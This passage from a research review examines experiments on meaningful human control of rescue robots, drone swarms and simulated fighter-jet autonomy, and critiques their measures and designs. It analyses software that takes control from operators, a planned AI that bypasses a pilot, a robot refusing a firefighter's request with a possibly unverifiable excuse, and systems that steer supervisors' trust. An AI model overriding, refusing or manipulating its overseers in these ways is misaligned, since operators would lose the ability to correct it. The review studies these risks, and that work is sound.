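The researchers chose the smoothing factor and the threshold by replaying the drives from 2016 and keeping the values that best reproduced when participants had switched. The threshold is therefore based on participants' behavior, whereas the firefighting agent's threshold came from survey answers.

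The exception for reversing covers an operator who is backing out of a corner. Otherwise the same rule applies whether the operator or the machine is driving. If the current driver is making poor progress, control switches to the other, on the assumption that the other will do better. At each switch, an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning sounds, a synthetic voice announces the new mode and a notice appears on the screen.

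### The simulated maze again

Seven months after the first experiment, 16 of its participants returned to the same maze. They drove once under mixed-initiative control and once under robot-initiative control, where only the software could switch control. The researchers compared these drives with the same participants' human-initiative drives from the first experiment.

| Who could switch | Time (seconds) | Workload | Switches | Of these, by the software |
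|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only (seven months earlier) | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Software only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Both | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |

Participants were fastest when both they and the software could switch, and they finished the cards faster in the two new modes than in the first experiment. Chiou and colleagues conclude that the software's timing was at least as good as the operators'. But every human-initiative drive came first, so participants had practised both the maze and the cards before they used the new switching software. Learning when to switch cannot explain the robot-initiative result, as the researchers point out, because participants could not switch in that mode, but they could still have become better drivers.

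*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) reports learning in both the driving and the secondary task of a similar search and rescue experiment, which is a reason to take practice into account. It also found that mixed-initiative and human-initiative control performed equally well in pure navigation.

When both the operator and the software could switch control, the software made only about one in ten of the switches. It may have helped mainly by reassuring operators. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful", and operators who believe this can concentrate on the cards.

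The maze also didn't test the switcher's hardest problem, which is when both drivers struggle at once. The noise and the cards were in different zones, so whenever one driver was struggling, the other was in a good position to take over. In a real disaster, the scanner may fail while the operator is on the radio. The switcher would then give authority over the robot to someone who is not watching and cannot use it.

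### A hazard sign and a struggle for control

The next experiment used a real robot in part of a university building, with a long corridor and two offices. Twelve people, eight of whom had been in an earlier experiment, searched three areas for victims and hazards. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After each area, participants marked on a floor plan what they had found, where it was and how the robot had got there, much as real operators do for a rescue team.

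A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and the wireless connection was weak in one office. Each participant used all three modes, in varied order.

| Mode | Time (seconds) | Workload | Switches | Of these, by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 366.3 | 38.9 | none | none |
| Operator can switch | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Both can switch | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

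Operators were significantly faster when only they could switch control than when they used teleoperation. Mixed-initiative control did not differ reliably from either mode, so the advantage it had in the simulation did not reappear.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to what they call conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The switcher was still measuring progress towards the centre of the room, so it registered a growing error and switched to autonomous driving. The operators then took back control. Participants said they generally trusted the switcher, but many felt restricted and sometimes found it intrusive.

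The switch counts fit this account. When both the operator and the software could switch, operators made about 11.7 switches, 2.6 more than when only they could switch. If every extra switch reversed one of the software's, operators undid about three in four of the software's switches. Drives in which the software switched more often also took longer (r = 0.68). This could be because conflict wasted time or because the software intervened more often for people who were already struggling.

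The conflict is a small failure of tracking. The operator had a new reason to act, which was to find out what the hazard was, but the software responded only to the destination set earlier. Operators with the right to switch back could correct this, but they had to keep doing so while driving.

### Reading the operator's attention and intent

In the later paper *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) had the software use an ordinary webcam to infer whether the operator was available to take over. This addresses the danger of handing control of a robot to someone who isn't looking.

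*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) extended this approach with HierEMICS, a switcher that applies seven ranked rules and accounts for both the operator's attention and intent. Intent matters in cases like the hazard sign, where slow progress towards the old destination is not a fault if the operator is heading for a new one. In a simulated disaster with 13 participants, HierEMICS led to fewer conflicts, collisions and switches than the original switcher. Completion time and workload did not differ significantly.

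Ramesh and colleagues instead built software that predicts which mode should leave the robot in better "health" over the next stretch of the route, and selects that mode. Health is a score that falls as noise or rough ground degrades the robot's performance. The researchers had programmed in the location of each problem, so the experiment did not test whether a robot could recognise the problems itself. Among 14 participants, the predictive system caused fewer conflicts than the 2021 switcher and gave a better user experience, with no significant difference in driving time.

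To count conflicts, Ramesh and colleagues asked participants to say "conflict" when they disagreed with a switch. The experimenter also counted every time an operator overrode the software within two seconds. Counting conflicts captures disagreement better than counting all switches. However, a low count could mean either that the software has improved or that operators have stopped objecting to switches or noticing them.

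Another approach is to give the operator better information. In *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), eight participants drove a robot with and without a health bar like those in video games. With the bar, they were more attentive and took control more often. Similarly, firefighting supervisors stepped in more often when they saw possible consequences.

Researchers are now applying these ideas to software agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that rules for transferring control could govern when an agent acts, requests information, seeks authorisation or returns control. These rules would have to account for whether an action is reversible and whether a human is available.

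### What speed, workload and switches leave out

Completion time measures how well the operator and software performed together, not how much control the operator had. In the simulated maze, participants were faster and reported less workload when they could not switch control than when only they could. By these two measures alone, removing the operator's switch button would be an improvement. But low workload, like low moral load in the triage study, can mean either relief or detachment.

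The number of switches seems to depend heavily on personal habit, so it may be a less direct measure of control than it looks. People who switched often in the first maze experiment also switched often seven months later under mixed-initiative control (r = 0.85), and frequent switchers did not perform better. HierEMICS reduced conflicts without significantly changing time or workload, so an experiment that measured only time and workload could have missed the improvement.

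The timing of an intervention may be more informative. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a robot exploring tunnels and let them intervene once in each. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. This difference is less certain than the published p-values suggest, because only five participants were experienced and the statistical test treats all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. The researchers also continued the simulation after each intervention and compared the area the robot explored with the area it would have explored alone. This separates the operator's contribution from the robot's, which the triage study's compliance score could not do.

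All these experiments are also based on the assumption that everyone agrees a good drive is fast and free of collisions. Participants recorded whether a victim was alive, but they never had to choose between victims or decide how long to stay with one. If an operator stopped beside a motionless person to check whether they were breathing, the 2021 switcher would detect that the robot was making no progress and, after about 20 updates, drive it to the next room. This would count as an improvement by the switcher's own measure, even though no one had made the moral decision to leave the victim.

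Ramesh and colleagues told participants that they and the software had equal authority to switch control and that neither was ultimately in charge. This is a reasonable way to study cooperation, but it raises a further question about tracing. If the robot hits a survivor two seconds after the software hands control to the operator, it is unclear who should answer for the injury.

### STAR-SKY and its pilot data

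*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a military simulator that uses similar measures and is explicitly intended to preserve meaningful human control. Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter jet, attack ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden zones. They fly without help, with a conventional autopilot, or in a dynamic mode, where an AI recommends taking over and the pilot accepts or refuses. Sensors record heart rate, breathing and brain activity.

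In the pilot data, average performance was 64% without help, 81% with the autopilot and 89% in the dynamic mode. Average workload, on a scale up to 20, was 14.4, 13.4 and 12.6 respectively. Paul and colleagues attribute these improvements to the growing autonomy, but they report neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. The averages would be consistent with eight flights per mode, for example four people flying each mode twice. In that case, with three targets per flight, the difference in missed strikes between the autopilot (12.5%) and the dynamic mode (8.3%) would be one strike.

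The listed order also puts the dynamic mode last in both rounds of the same mission, so it benefits from the pilots' practice in the earlier runs. The published results do not report how often pilots refused a recommendation or whether they were right to, which would be the most direct evidence of control this design could produce. Paul and colleagues also envisage letting the AI bypass the pilot when time is very short, but the pilot experiment did not test this.

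### A robot that declines a request

The Birmingham switcher could override its operator but did not explain why. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that refuses a request, with or without giving a reason. In a 20-minute computer game, 38 participants fought fires in a building with a robot. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire that needed both of them and spent 30 seconds out of the player's sight, helping a bystander leave the building.

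Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot could not come yet because it first had to help someone evacuate. During the game, players repeatedly rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

| Message | Trust before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference between the groups at the end was significant (p = 0.026). A longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, provides weaker evidence. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the first group and 5.79 in the second. These drops are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the first was significant.

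Apart from the reason it gave, the explanation was also longer and more polite, and it implied that the robot would come later. An equally polite message that didn't mention the bystander would show whether the moral reason itself mattered.

A robot can refuse a request and still be under human control. If a fire service wants its robots to put evacuation before firefighting, a robot that leaves a firefighter waiting because it is evacuating someone is tracking the service's reasons. But players never saw the bystander, so they could not check the robot's explanation, and a false one would probably have restored trust just as well. They also had no way to insist on help, so the game tested how people feel about a refusal, not whether they could overrule a wrong one.

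Its basic design could do both if researchers added a camera view and a button for insisting on an order, and made the robot's refusal justified in some rounds and mistaken in others. Supervisors with real control would insist mainly when the robot was wrong. Supervisors who always insisted would sometimes pull the robot away from a person who needed help getting out. If they never insisted, the robot could disregard their orders whenever it gave a plausible reason.

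## Search and rescue with and without a human supervisor

In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, 2025), 31 people guided a swarm of robots past hazards towards a target. At least one robot got closer to the target in 98% of tasks. This figure alone doesn't show how much the participants helped, because a swarm that heads for the target by itself might have reached, say, 95% without them.

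To find out, researchers can run the same task with nobody supervising the agent and subtract:

supervisor's contribution = team's score − agent's score alone

The runs with and without a human supervisor should otherwise be identical. Search and rescue suits this comparison because researchers can hide the same victims in both runs and count how many the team finds in each.

### HARIS: judging blurred images early

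*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) compares search and rescue with and without a human supervisor in HARIS, a simulator in which people work with a swarm of drones after a disaster. By default, a map has five drones and 12 places where there may be a casualty. The drones divide these places among themselves to keep their total energy use low. If nobody intervenes, a drone flies all the way to each place to find out whether anyone is there.

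The operator can reassign drones by hand. As a drone approaches a place, the operator also sees a camera image that starts out blurred and gradually sharpens. By clicking "Casualty" or "No Casualty" before the drone arrives, the operator saves it the rest of the journey. The score combines speed and accuracy:

score = classifications per minute × share of classifications that are correct

Hunt and colleagues ran the scenario without a human to give users a benchmark to beat. Here is how three invented runs would score:

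| | Minutes for 12 places | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm alone | 6 | 12 | 2 × 1.00 = 2 |
| Operator who judges images early | 3 | 9 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| Operator who guesses at once | 2 | 6 | 6 × 0.50 = 3 |

Both operators beat the swarm by half. But the first makes three mistakes and the second six, and any of these could be a casualty who gets no help. The formula counts a missed casualty the same as a false alarm at an empty spot, and enough speed offsets either mistake.

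The paper predicts that even untrained users will improve on the swarm's performance, but it describes a demonstration and reports no participants' scores. It can therefore be cited for the design of the comparison, but it does not establish the benefit claimed in its title.

Later work with HARIS has involved human participants but addressed other questions. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues asked 180 participants to deliver parcels with as few drones as possible. Forecasts of the completion time improved performance without significantly increasing workload. This is evidence that forecasts help operators, but it doesn't show how much an operator improves the drones' performance.

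*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding simulation, in which each operator had six drones and 20 minutes to find 18 to 20 targets in a town. The drones divided up the area automatically. Operators could reassign them, fly them manually or change how they searched, and an advising agent suggested up to three actions at a time. Teams performed significantly better with the advice than without.

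Removing the human from this simulation would be difficult. The drones' image recognition makes so many mistakes that the operator has to approve every find, and without that approval the drones would score nothing. To compare the drones with and without a supervisor, researchers would have to either let the drones approve their own finds or keep a human only to approve them.

### Twelve missions in Brisbane

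Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) kept a human supervisor in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They adapted the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams of robots search tunnels and caves for hidden objects. Their robots came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, whose team had tied for the top score in the final and came second on the tie-break.

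The study covers 16 missions, but only 12 belong to the comparison. The other four were hour-long, human-supervised runs in natural caves, which the researchers analysed afterwards. In those runs, the teams reported 16 of 44 objects, and the operators steered by joystick for only 3.6% of the time. This made the researchers wonder how much the robots needed an operator.

The comparison used three courses laid out at a test site in Brisbane, with ramps, rocks, narrow gaps and dead ends. Each course contained 16 objects, including ropes, helmets, drills and one mannequin representing a survivor. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, searched every course twice for 30 minutes, usually with three robots.

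In the supervised missions, the operator could steer a robot by joystick, set waypoints, mark priority areas or change a robot's task. In the autonomous missions, the operator started the robots and was then not allowed to control their movements. Safety staff followed the robots in both conditions and could stop them in an emergency.

Operators also reviewed the robots' detections in both conditions, because the robots raised many false alarms. In the autonomous missions, operators could confirm a detection but could not correct an object's type or position. The comparison therefore measures the effect of steering the robots and correcting their detections, while a human still decides which detections to accept.

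| Course | Operator | Objects found, supervised | Objects found, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the autonomous total as 81, but their records of the missions list only 79 finds within the time limit.

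Seven of the 11 extra finds come from one pair of missions on the second course, where a narrow passage held up the autonomous robots. The operator later said that a short push by joystick or a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. But when the robots searched the same course by themselves again, they found 14 objects. The two autonomous runs differed by as much as any supervised run differed from its autonomous counterpart.

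The supervised team won three of the six pairs, and the other three were ties. If supervision made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favor the same side a quarter of the time. The supervised teams also covered about 11% more ground and had two safety stops instead of three. Robinson and colleagues report this as a 34% reduction in safety stops, but the difference is one stop.

The operators' explanations are better evidence that supervision can help. They described moving robots away from dangerous ground and noticing unexplored branches that the robots had ignored. They mostly did this with high-level instructions and used the joystick for only about two minutes per mission. *To Swarm or Not to Swarm* also found an advantage in high-level direction. In its simulated sea rescue with 20 drones, people who assigned areas to the swarm found more objects, had better situation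 awareness and gave far fewer commands than people who routed each drone.

Supervision also had drawbacks. Operators reported more mental demand and effort when they could intervene. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators took over because they lacked confidence in the robots, then rolled them over and damaged them. Another felt a stronger urge to intervene on a day when he was in a bad mood, which is not the kind of reason a rescue service would want its robots to track.

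Both operators were highly experienced, but the robots' abilities surprised them when they watched the autonomous missions, and they planned to intervene less in future. This suggests that their mental models of the robots had been out of date. CSIRO's *Human robot alignment* (2026) describes a recent argument that human-robot teams need a shared understanding of each member's abilities and must keep it current. Keeping it current is harder when the robots' software keeps improving, as it did in the months before these missions.

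### The survivor who waited for a click

Teams scored one point for finding the survivor and one for finding a drill. They found the survivor in all 12 missions, so the supervised and autonomous teams did equally well on the measure that matters most in a rescue.

They differed in timing. The published times give these averages for the survivor:

| | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| A robot detects the survivor | 3 min 12 s | 4 min 7 s |
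| The operator looks at the detection | 6 min 13 s | 5 min 56 s |

The supervised robots reached the survivor almost a minute earlier, but the operators did not look at the image any sooner. In one supervised mission, a robot detected the survivor after 43 seconds, and the operator first looked at the image more than ten minutes later. An operator who is busy directing robots has less time to read their reports, and in a real rescue nobody would send help until someone had read them.

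Six missions per condition are too few for firm conclusions about timing. The researchers had not asked operators to review detections quickly. Each operator also did the supervised mission first, so by the autonomous mission they had already seen the course and might have recognised the objects faster. This fixed order may explain part of the delay.

The tunnel recordings of Jiang and colleagues, made with the same robot software, avoid both problems. The runs with and without an intervention are identical until the intervention, so neither practice nor earlier chance events can explain a difference between them. But the session ended as soon as a participant set a waypoint, so participants never saw its effect and could not correct a bad one.

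### Setting the width of a search

Supervisors in these experiments intervene through separate acts, such as clicking or setting a waypoint, and researchers learn little about what they are thinking between those acts. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) gave 51 participants a slider that they could adjust at any time. A ring of simulated robots searched a 50-by-50-kilometre square for 30 survivors, and the slider set the ring's radius from 1 to 10 kilometres.

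A wide ring moves faster and covers more ground before the fuel runs out. But the robots become more confident that they have found someone when more than one of them is within 2 kilometres, which happens more often in a narrow ring. The supervisor therefore has to choose between covering more ground and detecting people more reliably.

Participants also solved subtraction problems as a secondary task and reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted them. The researchers could then compare how many survivors the robots had found, how much the supervisor trusted them, and how wide the ring was at each point in time. This allowed them to see whether someone narrowed the ring before or after losing trust, which they could not have learned from a questionnaire at the end.

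Williams and colleagues used these records to predict trust. They measured performance as the recent rate of finds minus half the average rate so far, and fitted this equation:

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

A is how much trust carries over from one moment to the next, B is how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant. The equation has one set of values for good spells and another for bad ones, so trust can fall faster or slower than it recovers.

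The researchers sorted participants into three groups. About 59% lost and regained trust at similar speeds. Another 33% were "pessimistic", losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly. In the equation for this group, apart from the effect of performance, trust closes 1.2% of the gap to its resting level at each step in a bad spell (A = 0.988) and 0.3% in a good one (A = 0.997). The remaining 8% showed the opposite pattern, but the percentages imply that this group had only four people.

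Oddly, B is negative in the equation for the pessimistic group, so predicted trust falls as the robots do better. These participants probably weren't responding mainly to recent finds.

The published results concern the predictions of trust and do not cover whether moving the slider helped. The researchers could test this with their existing data by rerunning each search with the slider left at its default of 5.5 kilometres and comparing the number of survivors found. Even then, the reason for moving the slider could be unclear. A supervisor may narrow the ring because they distrust the robots, or because they trust the robots and have seen signs of survivors nearby.

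Williams and colleagues want future systems to estimate the supervisor's trust and guide that trust towards an appropriate level. This could stop people from relying on a poor system or underusing a good one. It would also let the system influence how readily its supervisor overrules it, so someone other than the system would have to decide what level is appropriate.

### Watching a mission or running it

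Many studies of drone supervision use recordings so that everyone sees the same events and researchers can choose exactly where errors occur. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 78 online workers and seven drone experts watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds. Each worker saw one recording, and each expert saw all five. The screen showed explanations of the drones' actions, for instance that they were flying lower because of mist. The recording then froze, and viewers answered questions about what was happening.

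In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. When two drones acted at once, 64% of the workers understood both events if the explanations were brief, compared with 48% if they were detailed. With about 16 workers per recording, this difference is two or three people, but many viewers complained that too much was happening too fast.

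Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' errors. But every recording included some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how often viewers would have accepted the same errors without one.

A viewer who accepts a false detection has misperceived the image, but it is uncertain whether an operator in the same situation would have lost control. An operator could have flown the drone closer or sent another to check, and one who had planned the search might also have known that nobody was likely to be there. But operators would have had other drones to manage and might never have looked at the image. All but one of the experts said they would have taken over a drone that asked for help with a mechanical failure, but they couldn't because they were watching a recording. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang name this lack of interaction as a limitation.

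*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It used seven-second clips recorded in HARIS. In each clip, one drone vanished, and 34 participants reported its colour and their workload. Workload seemed to stay high after the swarm shrank by a few drones, while small increases were easier to handle. These differences faded after large changes. The researchers had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but they count the fading as support for that prediction. They also acknowledge that software can do most monitoring, and that real operators would spend their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

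Recordings are therefore useful for testing whether people can notice something on a screen, which they must do to have control. Testing whether they can act on it in time requires a live simulation, where each participant's decisions change what happens next. However, participants soon face different situations, which makes them harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues' method is a compromise that works for one intervention, but not for an operator who must deal with the consequences for the next half hour.

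### When the score and control come apart

Outcomes are at most indirect evidence of human control. Comparing a supervised agent with one working alone makes this evidence more precise because it separates the supervisor's effect from the agent's ability, but each possible result still has more than one explanation.

| Result | Possible explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The team scores higher than the agent alone | The supervisor's actions helped | Whether the supervisor understood the situation and accepted responsibility |
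| Both score the same | The agent needed no help, or good and bad interventions cancelled out | Whether the supervisor could have corrected a serious error |
| The team scores lower | The supervisor made mistakes or slowed the agent down | Whether the supervisor was protecting something that the score leaves out |

A supervisor can raise the score without having much control. In Barr and colleagues' simulation, a supervisor who always followed the agent's top suggestion might find more targets than one who used their own judgment, but the agent would be making the decisions. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found that one way of sharing control with a robot made the work more efficient but reduced the operator's situation awareness, while another did the reverse.

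Equal scores are the hardest to interpret. On the third Brisbane course, the second operator's team found all 16 objects both with and without supervision. He had full authority and long experience, but nothing went wrong that he needed to correct. The result is good evidence that the robots could search that course by themselves, but it is almost no evidence of what he would have done if they had failed.

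A supervisor with real control may also lower the score on purpose. One Brisbane operator usually sent a second robot into the tunnel in case the first one fell. In an autonomous mission, a single robot searched the whole tunnel safely, so a backup would have been wasted. Suppose sending a backup means one fewer find in every mission but saves five finds when the first robot falls, which happens in one mission out of ten. The backup lowers the average score by half a find. A commander could still have good reason to send one if the tunnel is where people are most likely to be trapped, but the decision would look like a mistake under a score that counts a survivor the same as a drill.

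## How the designs compare and what a stronger experiment would need

None of the main experiments both required moral decisions and measured what a supervisor adds. The tunnel missions in Brisbane came close to measuring this, but nobody in them had to make a moral decision. Every participant in the triage experiments had to make moral decisions, but those experiments could not separate the supervisor's contribution from the agent's.

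| Emergency | Participants | Source of moral pressure | Who allocates decisions | Can the supervisor overrule? | Does the agent make mistakes? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic triage, professionals | 7 health professionals | Too few beds, patients getting worse | Fixed in two patterns; the agent in dynamic task allocation | Yes, except in supervised autonomy | None planted, but crude rules and lay advice | Interviews, ratings |
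| Pandemic triage, lay people | 21 people without medical training | The same | Fixed in two patterns; supervisor and agent in dynamic task allocation | Yes, except in supervised autonomy | None planted, but crude rules | Ratings, compliance with guidelines, match with stated values, survivors |
| Office fire | 72 people, mostly young graduates | Victims' lives against firefighters' safety | The agent, by predicted moral sensitivity | Yes | Hardly any | Trust, agreement, hit rate, cascade score |
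| Delivery drone | 274 people online | Only the blame for a crash | Fixed; software limits the options | Can reject all options but not restore any | None until an unavoidable crash | Correct choices, felt responsibility |
| Remote robot in a maze or building | 23, 16 and 12 trained operators | None | Operator, software or both | Yes, unless only the software can switch | Yes, from sensor noise and needless switches | Time, collisions, workload, switches |
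| Tunnel search in Brisbane | 2 expert operators | None | Operator or robots | Only in supervised missions | Yes, false alarms and stuck robots | Objects found, workload |
| Drone swarm after a disaster (HARIS) | A demonstration without reported scores | None beyond possible casualties | The swarm; the operator can reassign drones | Yes | None planted | Speed multiplied by accuracy |

### Scarce beds and separate rooms

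A designer must start with an emergency that forces moral decisions. Triage does this because beds are scarce, but a bed given to one patient is not available to the next, so participants who place patients differently soon face different situations. Five patients with three possible placements each allow 243 histories. No expert can grade every history in advance, which is why the expert in the lay study judged each patient without knowing which beds were free. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that wanting a natural task conflicted with experimental control.

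A burning building is easier to handle because a designer can put each dilemma in its own room with its own resources. A mistake in one room then need not change what the supervisor finds in the next. Separate resources make the scenario somewhat less realistic, since commanders in real fires do run out of crews.

Nobody is in danger in any of these simulations, so participants may be careless, or may step in too readily because a wrong intervention harms no one. A comparison between two conditions can still be valid if this affects both equally. An absolute figure, such as the 27% hit rate in the simulated office fire, may not carry over to a real fire.

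Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest replacing patient cards with film clips or live role players. Paying participants for correct decisions would also raise the stakes, but they would then be careful for the sake of the money. It might work better to tell them they will have to explain their decisions to experienced commanders afterwards, because a real supervisor may have to answer to an inquiry.

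### Students in the commander's chair

Most participants had never done the job they were simulating. In the office fire experiment, 67 of the 72 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, but they were not firefighters. Lay participants can show whether a display is readable or whether people notice a change in the agent. But if they leave a bad decision with the agent, they may not know that it is bad. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that newcomers probably find triage hard enough without also having to control an unfamiliar agent.

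Recruiting experts avoids this problem, but researchers have managed to recruit only a handful. Small samples make null results especially hard to interpret, including the one for felt control in the lay triage study. Faas and colleagues calculated before recruiting that they needed 271 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between their four groups. They could recruit that many because the drone task ran online and needed no expertise.

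### Autonomy, workload and involvement

The core experiments change several things at once when they vary how decisions are divided between the human and the agent. In the office fire, supervisors of the less autonomous agent had more work, more practice in making moral decisions and fewer decisions to monitor. Any of these could explain why they trusted its moral character more. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* suggests that a larger gap between the two thresholds could make the effects of autonomy clearer, but this would also increase the difference in workload.

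The triage patterns have the same problem. Moving from dynamic task allocation to supervised autonomy took away the participants' decisions, most of their work and their right to overrule the agent. The professionals objected mainly to losing the right to overrule, which a designer could have kept even if the agent made every decision.

The maze experiments come closer to a solution because operators also had to compare shapes, whether or not they were driving. Researchers studying moral decisions could likewise use a separate task to set the workload instead of letting it depend on the agent's autonomy.

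### Reliable agents and disputed errors

A supervisor's ability to correct an agent shows only when the agent is wrong. The researchers tested the office fire extensively to make it challenging but achievable, which was sensible for a study of trust. However, this also let a supervisor leave the agent alone and still see a good result. Among the triage and firefighting experiments, only the test with a biased agent deliberately gave the agent a fault.

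Researchers who plant errors need a defensible standard for what counts as one. In the lay triage study, that standard came from a single nurse, and in the office fire study it came from the survey about comfort with a robot deciding. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* argues that changing the resulting threshold of 4.2 would hardly affect the results because it was used only to calculate the rate of correct behaviour. That is true of the results for trust and agreement, but the hit rate and one of the five components of the control score depend directly on the threshold. If a fire service considered 4.8 the right threshold, many of the supervisors' supposed misses would count as correct decisions not to intervene.

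It may help to ask experts only whether a person should make a given decision. Experienced commanders may disagree about whether to send a crew to a trapped victim and still agree that a person should decide. Researchers need only that agreement to count a miss.

### Ratings from memory

Most measures of felt control and responsibility come from questionnaires given after a round. Van den Bosch and colleagues came to doubt this method because participants have to rate an earlier state of mind they may not remember well. Asking questions during the task would interrupt it. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend recreating a situation afterwards, letting the participant make the decision again, and interviewing them about it.

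Such an interview could also show whether a supervisor left a decision to the agent deliberately or because they had overlooked it.

Measures of performance need a baseline in which someone does the same task under other conditions. *FireGround* (2026), a simulation of house fires for testing robots, had no such baseline for teamwork. Fifteen people controlled the robots directly, three of them individually and twelve in teams of four. The researchers could not calculate how much teamwork had helped, because the individuals only fought fires while the teams also rescued civilians.

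### Which findings recur

A finding that recurs across the two triage experiments and the office fire experiment is less convincing than it would be if the studies were fully independent. All three use the same simulation software and overlapping statements about control, and several researchers worked on both triage studies. If those statements measure the strain of the task better than they measure control, all three experiments have that flaw.

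The best-supported finding is that people feel less responsible when they have less to decide. The triage professionals reported this in interviews, and a separate German group found a large effect with the delivery drone. The drop in moral load among lay participants is consistent with this, although it could also reflect relief.

In several of these studies, people's feeling of control was also a poor guide to their influence. Professionals felt in control while deferring to advice from lay raters, and drone supervisors with several buttons felt responsible for a crash that no button could prevent. Laboratory studies with arrow keys, from a different field, suggest the same.

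Biased advice influenced decisions in experiments on triage and in others on mental health emergencies. By comparison, the many studies in which supervisors seldom intervened are weak evidence of poor supervision. For example, Negrilă found that people seldom disagreed with the firefighting robot, but they also trusted it highly, and it gave them little reason to disagree.

*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some support, from outside emergencies, for the finding that half the supervisors in the office fire noticed no difference between the agents. In that study, people and a robot shared a task of 14 activities. When people could influence the division of work by voice, all knew that their commands affected it. In the other condition, only 31% could name the task constraints and the distance from hand to object as the reasons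 for the division, and another 30% said they had paid no attention to how the work was divided. People may understand the division better when they can change it by asking.

Other results come from one experiment each. Only the office fire experiment tested whether a list of possible consequences makes supervisors step in, and only the lay triage study found that dynamic task allocation gives the best compliance with guidelines. The advantage of supervised robots in Brisbane is based on two operators. Letting both the operator and the software switch control gave the fastest times in a simulated maze, but this result was not repeated with a real robot, where it gave no reliable advantage.

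### A search with planted errors

An experiment that avoids most of these problems could put fire officers with command experience in charge of a search robot. Each officer would supervise the robot for 24 minutes in each of four simulated buildings. The robot would make one decision a minute, and 6 of the 24 decisions in each building would be wrong.

Three of the six would be errors of fact. The robot might report that an office is empty although its camera image shows a hand behind a desk. The other three would be errors of judgement, in which the robot has the facts right but treats a moral decision as routine. It might close a fire door to slow the smoke while a victim is still calling from the other side.

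Ten other officers would review every event beforehand, using the same information the supervisor will have, and say whether the supervisor should step in. The researchers would use only events on which at least nine of the ten agree. If the reviewers answered at random, about 2% of events would pass. Each event would have its own room and resources, so every participant would face the same 96 decisions regardless of what they did earlier.

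The four rounds would combine two levels of autonomy with two levels of workload.

| | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Robot needs approval | 24 decisions, 6 radio calls | 24 decisions, 24 radio calls |
| Robot acts unless stopped | 24 decisions, 6 radio calls | 24 decisions, 24 radio calls |

In every round, the officer would have 40 seconds to respond to each decision. If the officer did nothing, the robot would drop the plan in the approval rounds and carry it out in the others. The decisions, the errors and the time to catch them would be the same in both kinds of round. Each radio call would take about 20 seconds to answer, so the calls would take up about 2 minutes per round under the light workload and 8 minutes under the heavy one.

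Approving a decision also takes a click, so in the rounds without approval, officers would click to acknowledge 24 short status messages. A pilot could use the NASA workload questionnaire to check whether this makes the two arrangements equally demanding, and the researchers could adjust the messages if it does not. Having to approve a plan may still make people think about it more, but that would be an effect of the arrangement itself and worth finding.

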